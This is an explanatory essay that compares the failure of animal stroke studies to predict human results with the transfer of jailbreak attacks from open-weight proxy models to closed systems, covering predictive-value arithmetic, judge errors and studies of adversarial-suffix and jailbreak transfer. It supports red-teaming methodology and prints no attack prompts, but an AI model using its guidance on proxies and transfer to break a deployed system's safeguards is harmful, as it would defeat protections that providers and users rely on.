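A researcher who knows which rats received the drug may, even without meaning to, handle them more gently, score their movements more generously or find reasons to exclude the ones that did badly. Blinding prevents this by hiding which animals got the drug. Randomization stops researchers from giving the drug to the healthier-looking animals, and concealing the allocation keeps the surgeon who causes the stroke from knowing what each animal will receive.

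Few animal researchers report taking these precautions. Entwistle and colleagues judged randomization adequate in 18 percent of the 1,257 studies they assessed and concealment adequate in 8 percent.

The effect on results is harder to determine. Pound and Ritskes-Hoitinga (2018), in *Is it possible to overcome issues of external validity in preclinical animal research?*, state that unblinded stroke studies overestimated the benefit of treatment by 13 percent, citing a 2008 analysis by Crossley and colleagues that combined 13 meta-analyses covering 15,635 animals. Van der Worp and colleagues describe the same analysis as finding a statistically significant effect of concealment, but not of blinding or randomization. Both descriptions can be true if 13 percent was the best estimate but was too uncertain to be statistically significant.

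Evidence from emergency medicine is stronger. Among 290 conference abstracts about research on animals or cells, the odds of a significant result were 3.2 times as high without blinding and 3.4 times as high without randomization. The odds were 5.2 times as high in studies with neither precaution as in studies with both. Laboratories that skip these precautions may differ from others in other ways too, so the missing precautions may not explain the whole difference.

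Small experiments add to the problem. In a large database of animal stroke research, the average experiment used about 15 animals. With so few animals, results vary widely by chance, and only a large apparent effect will reach statistical significance. The effects that do are therefore likely to be overestimates, and some will be flukes.

#### Publication bias

Researchers who find no effect often don't publish. *Publication Bias in Reports of Animal Stroke Studies Leads to Major Overstatement of Efficacy* (Sena, van der Worp and colleagues, 2010) estimated the effect of these missing results using that same database, which held 1,359 experiments on 16 stroke treatments. Only 2 percent of the publications reported no significant effect on infarct size.

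Sena and colleagues' method assumes that, in a complete set of data, imprecise experiments miss the true effect by a wide margin but about equally often in both directions. In the stroke data, the results of the imprecise experiments were skewed toward large benefits. Sena and colleagues estimated how many experiments were missing from the other side, filled them in with their most probable results, and recalculated the average.

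Sena and colleagues estimated that 214 experiments were missing. With those included, the average reduction in infarct size fell from 31.3 percent to 23.8 percent. The correction was much larger for some treatments, such as estrogens, whose benefit fell from 26.7 to 11.9 percent. For NXY-059 the method made no correction, possibly because there were too few studies to detect a gap. Sena and colleagues regard the numbers as approximate, since a lopsided pattern can have other causes, but they checked several of those and found them unlikely.

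Publication bias therefore made stroke treatments look roughly a third better than they were. The bias alone can't explain why they failed in patients, because a 24 percent reduction would still be a substantial benefit if it carried over.

#### Young, healthy animals and old, sick patients

Most people who have a stroke are elderly, and many have other illnesses. Up to 75 percent have high blood pressure when they reach the hospital, and up to 68 percent have high blood sugar. Van der Worp and colleagues found that the animals in stroke studies were almost always young. About 10 percent of studies used animals with high blood pressure, and fewer than 1 percent used animals with diabetes.

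The timing was just as unrealistic. For five drugs that went on to trials with more than 12,000 patients, the median delay between the start of the stroke and treatment in animals was ten minutes. Hardly anyone can get to a hospital, have a scan and receive a drug in that time. Tirilazad, one of the best-known failures, worked in animals that received it within ten minutes but failed in trials where patients received it within about five hours.

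Researchers also measured different outcomes in animals and people. They usually measured infarct size in animals after one to three days, whereas in human trials they measured how well patients could function after three months. Infarct size predicts function only moderately well in people, so a drug could shrink the infarct as it did in animals and still make no difference that a patient would notice.

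#### Species differences

Some failures come from differences between the animal's biology and ours. In 2006 six volunteers received TGN1412, an experimental antibody that acts on the immune system. Its developers had tested it in monkeys because monkeys are closely related to humans, and the volunteers' dose was 500 times smaller than the one that had been safe in animals. Within minutes all six began to have a violent immune reaction, which led to multiple organ failure. Blinding the monkey study or publishing every result would not have revealed the danger.

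An animal can also lack something that the harm depends on. Natalizumab, a drug for multiple sclerosis, worked in both animals and patients. But it had a severe side effect caused by a virus that rodents don't carry, so the rodent studies could not have detected it.

In practice these causes are difficult to separate. Researchers have also tested natalizumab as a stroke treatment. In a study across several laboratories, it reduced brain damage in mice when the artery stayed blocked but not when blood flow returned. *T Cell Response in Ischemic Stroke* attributes the difference to the stronger inflammation that follows a permanent blockage. Patients who received the drug within 24 hours of a stroke recovered no better than others, according to *Targeting CD4⁺ T cell infiltration*, a 2026 review. The reason could be a difference between species, or too few of the patients may have had the kind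 of stroke in which the drug works.

### Mice and human inflammation

Researchers have also tried to measure species differences directly by comparing which genes become more or less active during illness. In one well-known dispute, two teams drew opposite conclusions from the same data.

*Genomic responses in mouse models poorly mimic human inflammatory diseases* (Seok et al., 2013) compared people who had severe burns, other serious injuries or exposure to a bacterial toxin with mice in comparable conditions. For the genes whose activity changed significantly in people, the changes were almost unrelated to those in the matching mouse genes. Changes in one species accounted for between 0 and 10 percent of the variation in the other.

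Takao and Miyakawa (2015) reanalyzed the data and gave their paper nearly the same title, with "greatly" in place of "poorly". They kept only the genes whose activity had changed significantly in both people and mice. Among those genes, the changes in the two species were strongly correlated.

An invented example shows how both results can be correct. Suppose that 100 genes change in burn patients. In burned mice, 75 of the matching genes barely change, 22 change in the same direction as in people and three change in the opposite direction. Mice then match people on 22 percent of the 100 human genes, but on 88 percent of the 25 genes that changed in both species.

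The second figure is informative, because genes that changed in both species could have changed in opposite directions. But nobody can select genes that way until they have the human results. A researcher with only mouse data has to start from every gene that changed in mice. If that is 200 genes, and 22 of them change the same way in people, the agreement is 11 percent. Neither team selected genes in a way that shows such a researcher how much to believe a change seen in a mouse.

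### Can better studies fix the problem?

Pound and Ritskes-Hoitinga argue that better animal studies would help only a little. They accept that researchers can blind their experiments, use older and sicker animals and give drugs at realistic times, but the animal will still be a different species. Mice and humans have evolved separately for about 85 million years, with different diets, infections and immune systems, and a small difference in one receptor or enzyme can change how a whole pathway responds. Pound and Ritskes-Hoitinga would rather put the effort into methods based on human biology, such as miniature organs grown from human cells.

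Extrapolating from animals to people also raises a logical problem called the extrapolator's circle. To know whether a mechanism in mice is similar enough to the human one, researchers have to know how the human mechanism works. If they already know that, they may not have needed the mice. The method that Athéa and Heck describe partly solves this problem, because researchers have to compare the two species only where they are most likely to differ. That still requires some knowledge of the human mechanism, but much less than a full account.

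Van der Worp and colleagues are more hopeful. They think poor design, unrealistic conditions and unpublished results probably account for a good part of the failures, and that animal studies should meet standards like those for clinical trials. They also want human trials to stay closer to the conditions in which a treatment worked in animals.

Pound and Ritskes-Hoitinga reply that this has been tried. In 1999 a group of stroke researchers from universities and industry issued standards for animal studies, and by 2012 translation to patients had not improved. But they acknowledge that the studies were still poor, so the episode mostly shows that issuing standards doesn't make people follow them. Entwistle and colleagues cite a survey of animal experiments published in 2022, in which at most 2.5 percent had a valid, unbiased design. Rigorous animal studies have been too rare to show how often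 their results hold in patients.

Multi-laboratory trials are the best test so far, because they apply the methods of a large clinical trial to animals. The biggest is the US Stroke Preclinical Assessment Network (SPAN), which Lyden, Diniz and colleagues (2023) describe in *A multi-laboratory preclinical trial in rodents to assess treatment candidates*. Six laboratories tested six treatments on 2,615 rodents, half of them female. A separate center randomized the animals and sent out the drugs in identical vials. The people who scored the videos and brain scans did not know which treatment each animal had received.

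SPAN ran in four stages, and after each of the first three the organizers could drop treatments that looked futile. All six treatments passed the first stage, which used young, healthy mice. The organizers then added aging mice, obese mice with high blood sugar, and rats with high blood pressure. They dropped three treatments after the second stage and two after the third (Lamb, Nagarkatti and colleagues, 2026, *Methods for randomized, blinded, controlled evaluation of putative disease interventions*). Only uric acid, a natural antioxidant, passed all four stages.

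SPAN eliminated five of six treatments that peer reviewers had chosen as worth testing, so it is a much stricter filter than ordinary animal research. It is not yet known whether the treatments it selects help patients. Uric acid improved the main outcome, a test of how an animal turns in a corner about a month after the stroke, but showed no benefit on the secondary outcomes, according to Medical Xpress' *Research team describes new preclinical system to better turn lab discoveries* (2023). A later analysis, *Uric Acid Stroke Cerebroprotection Transcended Sex, Age, and Comorbidities* (2025), concluded that the drug protected animals of different ages, sexes and states of health. An earlier human trial had found no overall benefit. It did find a benefit in a group of 45 patients whose clots doctors had also removed mechanically, but *The hazards of chasing subgroups in neutral stroke trials*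 notes that researchers picked out this group only after the trial. SPAN's animals resembled those patients because the experimenters restored blood flow by removing the blockage, so a new trial in such patients would be a fair test of the method.

Rigorous trials can also disagree. One of the treatments SPAN dropped was remote ischemic conditioning, which briefly cuts off blood to a limb to try to make the brain more resistant to damage. *Multicenter Translational Trial of Remote Ischemic Conditioning in Acute Ischemic Stroke* (Beretta, Tettamanti and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 164 rodents in seven Italian laboratories, again with randomization and blinding. Fifty-five percent of the treated animals had a good outcome, compared with 36 percent of the others. These animals were all young adults, and the researchers assessed them after two days, while SPAN included old and sick animals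 and waited a month. Human trials of the treatment also conflict.

Using several laboratories seems to make animal results more reliable, even without more animals. Voelkl, Vogt and colleagues (2018), in *Reproducibility of preclinical animal research improves with heterogeneity of study samples*, ran simulations based on 440 studies of 13 treatments. They compared experiments in a single laboratory with experiments that spread the same number of animals over two to four. With several laboratories, the range of uncertainty around the result included the true effect up to 42 percentage points more often. Adding animals in a single laboratory made the range include the true effect less often, because it gave a more precise estimate of an effect that was partly specific to that laboratory. The "true effect" here is the effect in animals generally, so the simulations can't show how many results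 would hold in people.

This evidence suggests that better study design can remove many false leads before they reach patients, which is a large part of what the optimists hope for. Pound and Ritskes-Hoitinga are right that it can't remove the biological differences between mice and people. We don't know how much failure would remain with better design, and no brain-protecting treatment has yet passed a multi-laboratory animal trial and then been shown to work in patients.

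### Which causes have a counterpart in red-teaming

The 5 percent approval rate is not a good rough estimate of how often attacks transfer to closed systems. Treatments can fall short of approval because of side effects, cost or lack of interest, none of which stops an attack from working on a closed system. The reasons that results in animals fail to hold in people are more useful for understanding why attacks fail to transfer.

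A person scoring replies may count borderline ones as successes if they know the replies came from a promising new attack. The tester can easily blind the scorer by removing the names of the model and the attack and mixing in replies to ordinary requests. An automated judge has no stake in the result, but it can make the same mistake every time, such as counting nonsense as compliance, and blinding won't correct that.

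Small samples give imprecise estimates. If an attack succeeds on three of 15 requests, the measured rate is 20 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 45 percent. Testing more requests is much easier than testing more rats, but sending them all to Larch is like using a single laboratory for an animal study. Spreading them over several open-weight models is closer to what Voelkl and colleagues recommend.

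A tester who tries 20 attacks and publishes only the two that worked gives readers the impression that models are easy to break. Similarly, transfer looks more common than it is if someone tries an attack on five closed systems and reports only the one where it worked. Choosing the best of many attacks also exaggerates that attack's success rate, unless the tester measures the rate on new cases, as CAISI did in its hijacking tests.

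Studying only attacks that work on both Larch and Heron would be much like Takao and Miyakawa's selection of genes after the fact. The two models would look alike, but a tester who has only Larch couldn't use the comparison to work out which of Larch's weaknesses Heron shares.

**Unrealistic conditions.** Testing Larch on one's own machine, with no filters and no limit on attempts, is rather like testing a drug on healthy young rats that get it within ten minutes. An attack that needs 500 tries may be useless against Heron if the provider suspends accounts after 20. Testers can make the conditions somewhat more realistic by adding filters to Larch and limiting attempts, but they can only guess at Heron's actual filters and limits.

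**Differences in kind.** Two models can differ in how they learned to refuse, and a better experiment won't remove that difference. Heron may also have something that Larch lacks, just as people carry a virus that rodents don't. If Heron can send email and Larch can't, testing Larch alone won't reveal an attack that makes Heron forward private messages. But the extrapolator's circle is less of a problem in AI than in medicine, because a tester who can query Heron can try the attack on it without first understanding its mechanism.

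## How to calculate what a proxy result predicts

When an attack works on Larch, a tester wants to know how likely it is to work on Heron. The tester can calculate that probability with the same arithmetic doctors use to work out how likely a patient is to have a disease after a positive screening test. The 5 percent approval rate and the 86 percent concordance ratio from animal research don't give this kind of probability.

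### What a success on the proxy is worth

Suppose a tester has 1,000 candidate attacks and, unusually, tries them all on both models. Fifty work on Heron, and 40 of those also work on Larch. However, 190 of the 950 that fail on Heron also work on Larch.

| | Works on Heron | Fails on Heron | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works on Larch (flagged) | 40 | 190 | 230 |
| Fails on Larch (cleared) | 10 | 760 | 770 |
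| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Four percentages describe how well Larch did as a proxy:

- Sensitivity is the share of the attacks that work on Heron that Larch flags. Here it is 40 out of 50, or 80 percent.
- Specificity is the share of the attacks that fail on Heron that Larch clears. Here it is 760 out of 950, also 80 percent. The remaining 20 percent is the false-positive rate.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged attacks that work on Heron, 40 out of 230, or 17 percent.
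- Negative predictive value is the share of cleared attacks that fail on Heron, 760 out of 770, or 99 percent.

The positive predictive value is the same as the transfer rate, provided that the tester replays every attack that worked on Larch.

Larch correctly classifies 80 percent of the attacks that work on Heron and 80 percent of those that don't, yet more than four in five of the attacks it flags fail against Heron. Before screening, the attacks that fail outnumber those that work by 19 to 1, so a 20 percent error rate among them produces far more false alarms than real finds.

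*When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016), a study of drug research, gives a quick way to do this calculation. The odds that a candidate is good after it passes the test equal the odds before the test multiplied by the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate. Here the odds start at 1 to 19, and multiplying by 80/20 gives 4 to 19, a probability of 17 percent. If the false-positive rate were 2 percent, the multiplier would be 40 and the odds would be 40 to 19, a probability of 68 percent.

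| Version of the example | Flagged | Flagged and real | Positive predictive value | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 230 | 40 | 17% | 10 |
| False-positive rate cut to 2% | 59 | 40 | 68% | 10 |
| Sensitivity raised to 100% | 240 | 50 | 21% | 0 |
| 300 of the 1,000 attacks work on Heron | 380 | 240 | 63% | 60 |
| 5 of the 1,000 attacks work on Heron | 203 | 4 | 2% | 1 |

Fewer false positives would quadruple the transfer rate, while perfect sensitivity would hardly improve it. A tester can reduce false positives by requiring an attack to work on Larch several times or by using a stricter judge, though either change will probably also lower sensitivity somewhat.

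Larch has the same sensitivity and specificity in the last two rows as in the first, so it is an equally good proxy. The transfer rate still ranges from 2 to 63 percent because Heron is vulnerable to a different share of the attacks in each row. A low transfer rate alone therefore can't show whether Larch is a bad proxy or Heron is hard to attack.

A second open-weight model can help if its errors are independent of Larch's. If it also has the same error rates, an attack that works on both models has odds of 16 to 19 of being real, or a 46 percent chance, though only 32 of the 50 real attacks work on both. If it makes the same errors as Larch, it adds nothing. Scannell and Bosley show that a second test even lowers the positive predictive value if its results correlate closely with the first test's but only weakly with the real outcome. Agreement between two open models is therefore not,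 by itself, good evidence about Heron.

### The attacks that the proxy misses

Because 95 percent of the candidates fail on Heron, someone who never ran Larch and predicted that every attack would fail there would be right 95 percent of the time. The negative predictive value of 99 percent is only 4 percentage points higher.

The ten missed attacks may matter more than the 190 false alarms, because a replay on Heron would expose the false alarms but not the missed attacks. Scannell, Bosley and colleagues describe a similar problem for drug companies in *Predictive validity in drug discovery*. Only compounds that did well in earlier tests reach patients, so companies almost never learn which ones they were wrong to reject.

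The ten are also unlikely to be random. Some may depend on a tool or language that Larch lacks, and many more like them may exist outside the original 1,000. If Heron's developer fixes all 40 weaknesses that Larch revealed, the remaining attacks are those that testing on Larch does not find, but a criminal working directly on Heron could find them.

To look for missed attacks, a tester has to replay some of the 770 that Larch cleared. A random sample of 100 has about a one in four chance of including none of the ten missed attacks, so replaying all 770 is better if the provider allows it.

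Sensitivity is also hard to estimate, because doing so requires a set of attacks already known to work on Heron. Van der Staay and colleagues describe the same difficulty for diseases with only a few weakly effective drugs, where researchers have little to check an animal model against. If testers know of ten attacks that work on Heron and Larch flags eight, the true sensitivity could plausibly be from about 50 to 94 percent.

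### Why a better proxy can beat a bigger search

Between 1950 and 2010, the inflation-adjusted cost of research and development per new drug rose nearly a hundredfold, even though laboratories became enormously faster at making and testing compounds. Scannell and Bosley suspected that the tests had become worse at predicting what would help patients, and that this had canceled out the gains in speed.

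In Scannell and Bosley's model, every compound has two scores: its result in a laboratory test and how well it would do in patients, which nobody knows yet. They measure predictive validity by the correlation between the two scores, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if the test score predicts the patient score exactly. A company takes forward every compound that scores above a cutoff on the test. Those that also clear a second cutoff in patients are real successes, and the positive predictive value is their share of the compounds taken forward.

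Testing more compounds helps because the company can be choosier. If it needs one compound, it can take the best of 100 or, with ten times the capacity, the best of 1,000. Assuming that scores follow a bell curve, this raises the cutoff from 2.3 to 3.1 standard deviations above average. (The standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread. On a bell curve, about two thirds lie within one standard deviation of the average.)

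Suppose that 1 percent of compounds would work in patients, the company takes forward the top one in 10,000, and the correlation is 0.4. Under the model, about 21 percent of the chosen compounds work. If the company tests ten times as many compounds and takes the top one in 100,000, that share rises to 28 percent. If the company instead tests the original number with a correlation of 0.5, the share rises to 35 percent.

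Scannell and Bosley found that over much of the range they examined, raising the correlation by 0.1 helped more than a tenfold increase in the number of compounds did. They also tried chaining tests, with each test passing the top tenth of compounds. For each good compound found, a single test with a correlation of 0.9 screened 14 compounds, while three tests in a row with correlations of 0.6 screened 70. More of the compounds selected by the three tests were bad.

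This result depends on good candidates being rare. When about 30 percent of candidates are good, even a test with a correlation of 0.4 picks mostly good ones. Testing more compounds is also well worth it if the correlation is already high and good candidates are extremely rare, but it achieves almost nothing if the correlation is near zero.

The history of antibiotics fits the model. Scannell and colleagues report that screening a few hundred compounds in live animals in the 1930s was more productive than screening about ten million compounds against isolated bacterial targets around 2000. Other things changed in those 70 years, and the easiest drugs to find may already have been found, so this is more an illustration than a test of the model.

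Under this model, running another 10,000 attacks on Larch may be less useful to red-teamers than finding an open model slightly more like Heron. This matters most for unreleased systems, because outsiders cannot replay attacks on them to weed out a weak proxy's false positives.

Testers have a better chance than drug companies of measuring the correlation. Scannell and colleagues note that it takes hundreds of compounds with known results in patients to distinguish a correlation of 0.5 from one of 0.7 with confidence. A tester can replay several hundred attacks in a day, but should choose them at random from the whole collection. If the tester chooses only attacks that did well on Larch, their Larch scores will be similar, which usually makes the correlation look weaker than it is.

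### What to expect from the best attacks

A tester usually cares most about the attacks that did best on Larch. Under the same model, an attack's expected score on Heron is its Larch score multiplied by the correlation, with each score measured in standard deviations above that system's average. An attack that scores 2.5 on Larch has an expected score of 1.25 on Heron if the correlation is 0.5, and 2.25 if it is 0.9. Statisticians call this drop toward the average regression to the mean.

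Individual attacks will vary around the forecast. With a correlation of 0.5, about 95 percent of attacks that score 2.5 on Larch will score between −0.4 and 2.9 on Heron. Around 7 percent will score at least as high on Heron as on Larch, and another 7 percent will score below the average attack on Heron. With a correlation of 0.9, the 95 percent range narrows to between 1.4 and 3.1.

The forecast places an attack relative to others on the same model, so a high correlation can go with a very low success rate. Suppose the average attack succeeds 30 percent of the time on Larch, with a standard deviation of 20 points, and 2 percent of the time on Heron, with a standard deviation of 2 points. An attack that scores 2.5 on Larch succeeds there 80 percent of the time. Its expected success rate on Heron is 4.5 percent if the correlation is 0.5 and only 6.5 percent if it is 0.9. (Real success rates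 often bunch up near zero, so a bell curve is only a rough fit.)

The attacks that do best on Larch do worse elsewhere for two reasons. Some were lucky and would do worse if the tester ran them on Larch again. Others exploit a quirk that only Larch has. More runs on Larch will expose the lucky attacks but not the ones that rely on a quirk.

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, removed the effect of luck in choosing prompts. They collected 20 replies to every prompt from each of 150 small open models. They used half of one model's replies to pick the tenth of prompts that worked best on it, then used the other half to measure how often it complied with those prompts. A second model, trained separately on the same data, complied with them 93 percent as often. All of these models had the same design and the same safety training,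 so a tester should expect a larger drop between Larch and Heron.

### Cheap tests that stand in for costly ones

A proxy can also be a faster test on the same model. Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, asked whether quick tests could predict how well models would resist a much slower set of attacks. The slower set combined six existing methods, which together produced 727 inputs for each of 300 harmful requests. They ran these on 33 small open-weight models and counted a request as a success if any of its 727 inputs worked. This took about 29 minutes of computing per request.

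They compared three cheap tests:

- sending the harmful request with no disguise, which took about a second
- starting the model's answer for it with a few words of agreement
- using gradients to alter the numbers that represent the request inside the model, which took about five seconds

Across model families, the plain request ranked the models best. Its rank correlation with the compute-intensive attacks was 0.94, compared with 0.79 and 0.90 for the other two tests. But it predicted the actual success rates poorly, because nearly all the models refused nearly all plain requests. Only the most vulnerable ones complied more than about 5 percent of the time. The gradient-based test predicted success rates better, with a linear correlation of 0.87. Plain requests also needed a sample of at least 50, since with fewer it is hard to tell a model that complies 1 percent of the time from one that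 never does.

These correlations are across models, so they show whether a quick test can identify the weaker of two models, but not whether a particular attack that works on one model will work on another. The 33 models ranged from very weak to fairly robust, which makes them easier to rank than a handful of leading closed systems would be. Beyer and colleagues tested no closed systems. The plain request would also have been badly misleading about at least one recent open model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which refused every plain request but almost never resisted three simple jailbreaks.

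### Why transfer rates are hard to compare

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many comparisons of attack success rates are meaningless. They give the analogy of a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. Both numbers may be accurate, but they measure different things. Two success rates are comparable only if they accurately estimate the same underlying probability. Transfer rates have this problem twice, because each involves measurements on two models.

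#### Which attacks count

In the example of 1,000 attacks, the tester could report that 17 percent of Larch's successes transferred to Heron. Someone else might divide the same 40 transferred attacks by all 1,000 and report 4 percent, or by the 50 that work on Heron and report 80 percent. A reader needs to know whether the tester replayed every attack on Heron or only the ones that had worked on Larch.

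The choice matters for ordinary success rates too. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which participants made 271,588 attempts. They saw the model's response to each attempt before choosing which to submit for judging. They submitted 67,634, of which 8,648 succeeded, so the success rate was 3 percent per attempt or 13 percent per submission.

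Published collections of attacks can also bias a later study. Dziemian and colleagues released 95 attacks that had worked on Alibaba's open model Qwen but on none of the closed models in the competition. This was a sensible precaution, but anyone who replays only those 95 attacks on the same closed models should expect a transfer rate close to zero.

Innocuous requests in the test set can instead raise the transfer rate, because most models will answer them. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from a well-known comparison of jailbreaks by Chu and colleagues. They found that some were innocuous, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps, and judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's rules for only one of the ten requests in the political activities category. Suppose 40 attacks succeed on Larch, ten of them with innocuous requests that Heron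 also answers. If only three of the other 30 work on Heron, the transfer rate is 33 percent with the innocuous requests and 10 percent without them.

#### How many tries count

An attack that works 1 percent of the time has a 98 percent chance of working at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues use this to criticize a study by Huang and colleagues, which reported a success rate of 89 percent for their own method and 31 percent for a rival. Huang and colleagues gave their method 392 chances on each request but judged the rival on a single reply.

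Repeating a plain request many times can appear to work almost as well as a sophisticated attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 undisguised requests to a version of Llama 2, 50 times each, with the model's randomness set high. At least one reply counted as a success for 83 percent of the requests. The best jailbreak in the original comparison scored 88 percent on that model, although with a different judge.

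The same data can look mild or alarming depending on how you count successes. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), participants in another competition succeeded in about 62,000 of 1.8 million attempts, or 3 percent. But they got every model to show every targeted behavior at least once, so the success rate per combination of model and behavior was 100 percent.

In a transfer study, the tester has to choose the number of tries separately for the proxy and the target. If an attack has a 5 percent chance of working on Heron on each try, its measured transfer rate will be 5 percent with one try and 64 percent with 20. It makes sense to allow as many tries as a real attacker would get, but two studies can be compared fairly only if both allow the same number.

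#### Who decides what counts as success

Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of a judge's mistakes:

measured rate = (share of real successes the judge catches × true rate) + (share of failures the judge counts as successes × (1 − true rate))

In their example, an attack succeeds half the time on each of two systems, and the judge correctly labels 80 percent of the replies from each. Yet the measured success rate is 46 percent on one system and 60 percent on the other. This happens if, for instance, the judge recognizes 76 percent of real successes and counts 16 percent of failures as successes on the first system, while on the second those rates are 90 percent and 30 percent.

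Counting failures as successes is especially damaging when the target is robust. Suppose a judge recognizes 90 percent of real successes but also counts 5 percent of failures as successes. If an attack really works 60 percent of the time on Larch, the measured rate will be 56 percent, which is close. If it really works 1 percent of the time on Heron, the measured rate will be about 6 percent, and roughly five out of six recorded successes will be false. Most of the apparent transfer to a well-defended system can therefore be judging error, so a person should check the successes on the target before anyone reports them.

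Judges make mistakes often enough for this to matter. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 replies that one automated judge had marked as harmful. Four other judges did only slightly better than chance on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. The sample left out replies that the first judge had recognized as harmless, including most plain refusals, so the judges would probably do better on ordinary data. But the mistakes inflated some attacks' success rates more than others. In one comparison, the attack with the highest measured success rate had the lowest after correction for false positives. That attack generates up to 10,000 variations of each request, which gives the judge many chances to make a mistake.

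A judge's threshold can also change which model looks safer. Chouldechova and colleagues cite tests by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which a rule-based judge rated a jailbreak less successful on Claude Haiku (24 percent) than on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (40 percent). With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64 percent for Haiku and 36 percent for Sonnet.

Some judges also give different verdicts on the same reply. In *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026), requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one lowered success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points. Turning off the judge's randomness eliminated the drop, and the ranking of the attacks stayed the same throughout. This error is easy to fix, unlike the systematic mistakes described in *A Coin Flip for Safety*.

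#### Whether the attack works twice

Suppose a tester finds 100 attacks that each worked once on Larch, and 40 of them work on Heron. The tester then runs the same 100 attacks on Larch again, and only 50 work. An identical copy of Larch would have scored about 50 percent, so Heron's 40 percent is close to the highest transfer rate the tester could expect, and it doesn't show that the models are quite different.

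A target that is easier to attack than Larch could exceed the ceiling. The ceiling also rises with the number of tries, so the tester should give Larch as many tries in the rerun as Heron gets in the replay. But without a rerun on the proxy, the tester can't tell whether a low transfer rate reflects a difference between the models or attacks that were unreliable to begin with.

Chang and colleagues' results show that the ceiling can be well below 100 percent even for nearly identical models. They took prompts that broke a model at least nine times in ten, then repeated the safety training on the same base model with the examples in a different order. Only 75 percent of those prompts broke the new version that often. The figure was 61 percent for a model whose initial training was separate but used the same data, which is fairly high when compared with 75 percent rather than 100.

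Noise also puts a ceiling on correlations, and a correction published by the psychologist Charles Spearman in 1904 allows for this. The tester measures each model twice and calculates its reliability, which is how closely the two sets of results agree. The tester then divides the correlation between the models by the square root of the product of their reliabilities to estimate what the correlation would be without noise. For example, if the measured correlation is 0.40 and the reliabilities are 0.5 for Larch and 0.8 for Heron, the corrected correlation is 0.40 ÷ √0.40, or 0.63.

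The corrected figure is the better measure of how similar Larch and Heron are. But the tester should use 0.40 to predict the result of a similar test on Heron from a single noisy result on Larch.

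## Which open models share vulnerabilities

Researchers can study transfer most thoroughly when both models are open, because they can run every attack on both, including attacks that failed on the first, and look inside both for differences that might explain the results. Chang and colleagues did this with nearly identical models. Models from different developers provide a more realistic test, and one early study found little transfer between them.

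### The first claims of universal transfer

In 2023 Zou and colleagues published a method that uses a model's gradients to search for a short string of apparent nonsense. Adding the string to a harmful request makes the model more likely to comply. Some strings found on small open models also worked on other models, including closed ones, and many researchers came to believe that such strings would work on almost any model.

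In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested that belief on 13 open models. They searched for new strings on the same source models Zou and colleagues had used, then measured how much each string raised the rate of harmful answers to 25 requests. The strings worked on a few other models but had almost no effect on six, all from the Gemma, Llama 2 and Starling families.

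Strings didn't transfer even between the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. They barely worked on the models they were made for, which makes the failure less surprising. Strings made for the larger version raised its rate of harmful answers by an average of only 4 percentage points.

Developers had trained all six resistant models with preference optimization, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. Models that had learned safe behavior only by fine-tuning, here meaning imitating example answers, were much easier to break. One of these was a Llama 2 model that Meade and colleagues had trained on the answers of Llama 2's own chat version. It gave harmful answers to only 0.2 percent of plain requests, so it looked about as safe as the chat version. But after 100 steps of searching, strings raised the rate of harmful answers by at least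 40 percentage points on this and other fine-tuned models, while the rate for the original Llama 2 chat model did not rise.

The journal version of Meade and colleagues' paper, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025), complicated both findings. They added two other automated attacks and again found inconsistent transfer. They also trained one small model on the same data with each training method, and the two versions were equally easy to break. They suspect that the model was too small or had too little data for preference optimization to work well. Either way, the training method alone doesn't explain why some models resist attacks.

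Lin et al. (2025) argue in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks* that nonsense strings fail to transfer when they fit the source model too closely. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies three statistical properties that correlate strongly with successful transfer.

### How strong an attack is on its source

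Angell, Brinkmann and He studied a much wider range of attacks in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (2025). They applied 33 jailbreak strategies, including role-play, persuasion and ciphers, to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 inputs. They ran every input ten times on each of 20 open-weight models, collecting more than two million responses. The models came from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and ranged from 500 million to 70 billion parameters. Any model can be the source and any other the target, so the 20 models make 380 ordered pairs.

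An automated judge scored each response from 0, for a refusal or a useless answer, to 1, for an answer that fully helped with the harmful request. Angell and colleagues used these scores in two ways:

- An input's strength on the source is the average of its ten scores.
- An input succeeds on the target if the highest of its ten scores there is at least 0.5.

An input that scores 0.8 twice and 0 eight times has a strength of 0.16, but it counts as a success. Using different measures for the two models is reasonable because an attacker needs only one useful answer from the target, while the average measures how consistently the input defeats the source.

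A single response per input would have been a poor guide to either, because the ten scores for nearly one in five inputs ranged from 0 to 1. In a talk about the work, Angell (2026) said that even ten responses are far too few, because they miss harmful answers that a model gives only rarely.

### Measuring how alike two models are

Angell and colleagues expected strong attacks to transfer more predictably between models with high representation similarity, meaning models that encode the same inputs in much the same arrangement. Comparing activations directly doesn't work, because one model may have 2,048 numbers at a given point and another 8,192, with no way to match them up. The researchers therefore compared which prompts each model places close together, using a measure that Huh and colleagues had developed:

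1. Give both models the same 10,000 harmless prompts.
2. For each prompt, record the activations at the last piece of text, four fifths of the way through the model's layers.
3. Treat those activations as coordinates, and link each prompt to the 100 other prompts nearest to it.
4. Divide the number of links that the two models share by the number that appear in at least one of them.

If G_A and G_B are the sets of links for the two models, then:

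similarity = |G_A ∩ G_B| ÷ |G_A ∪ G_B|

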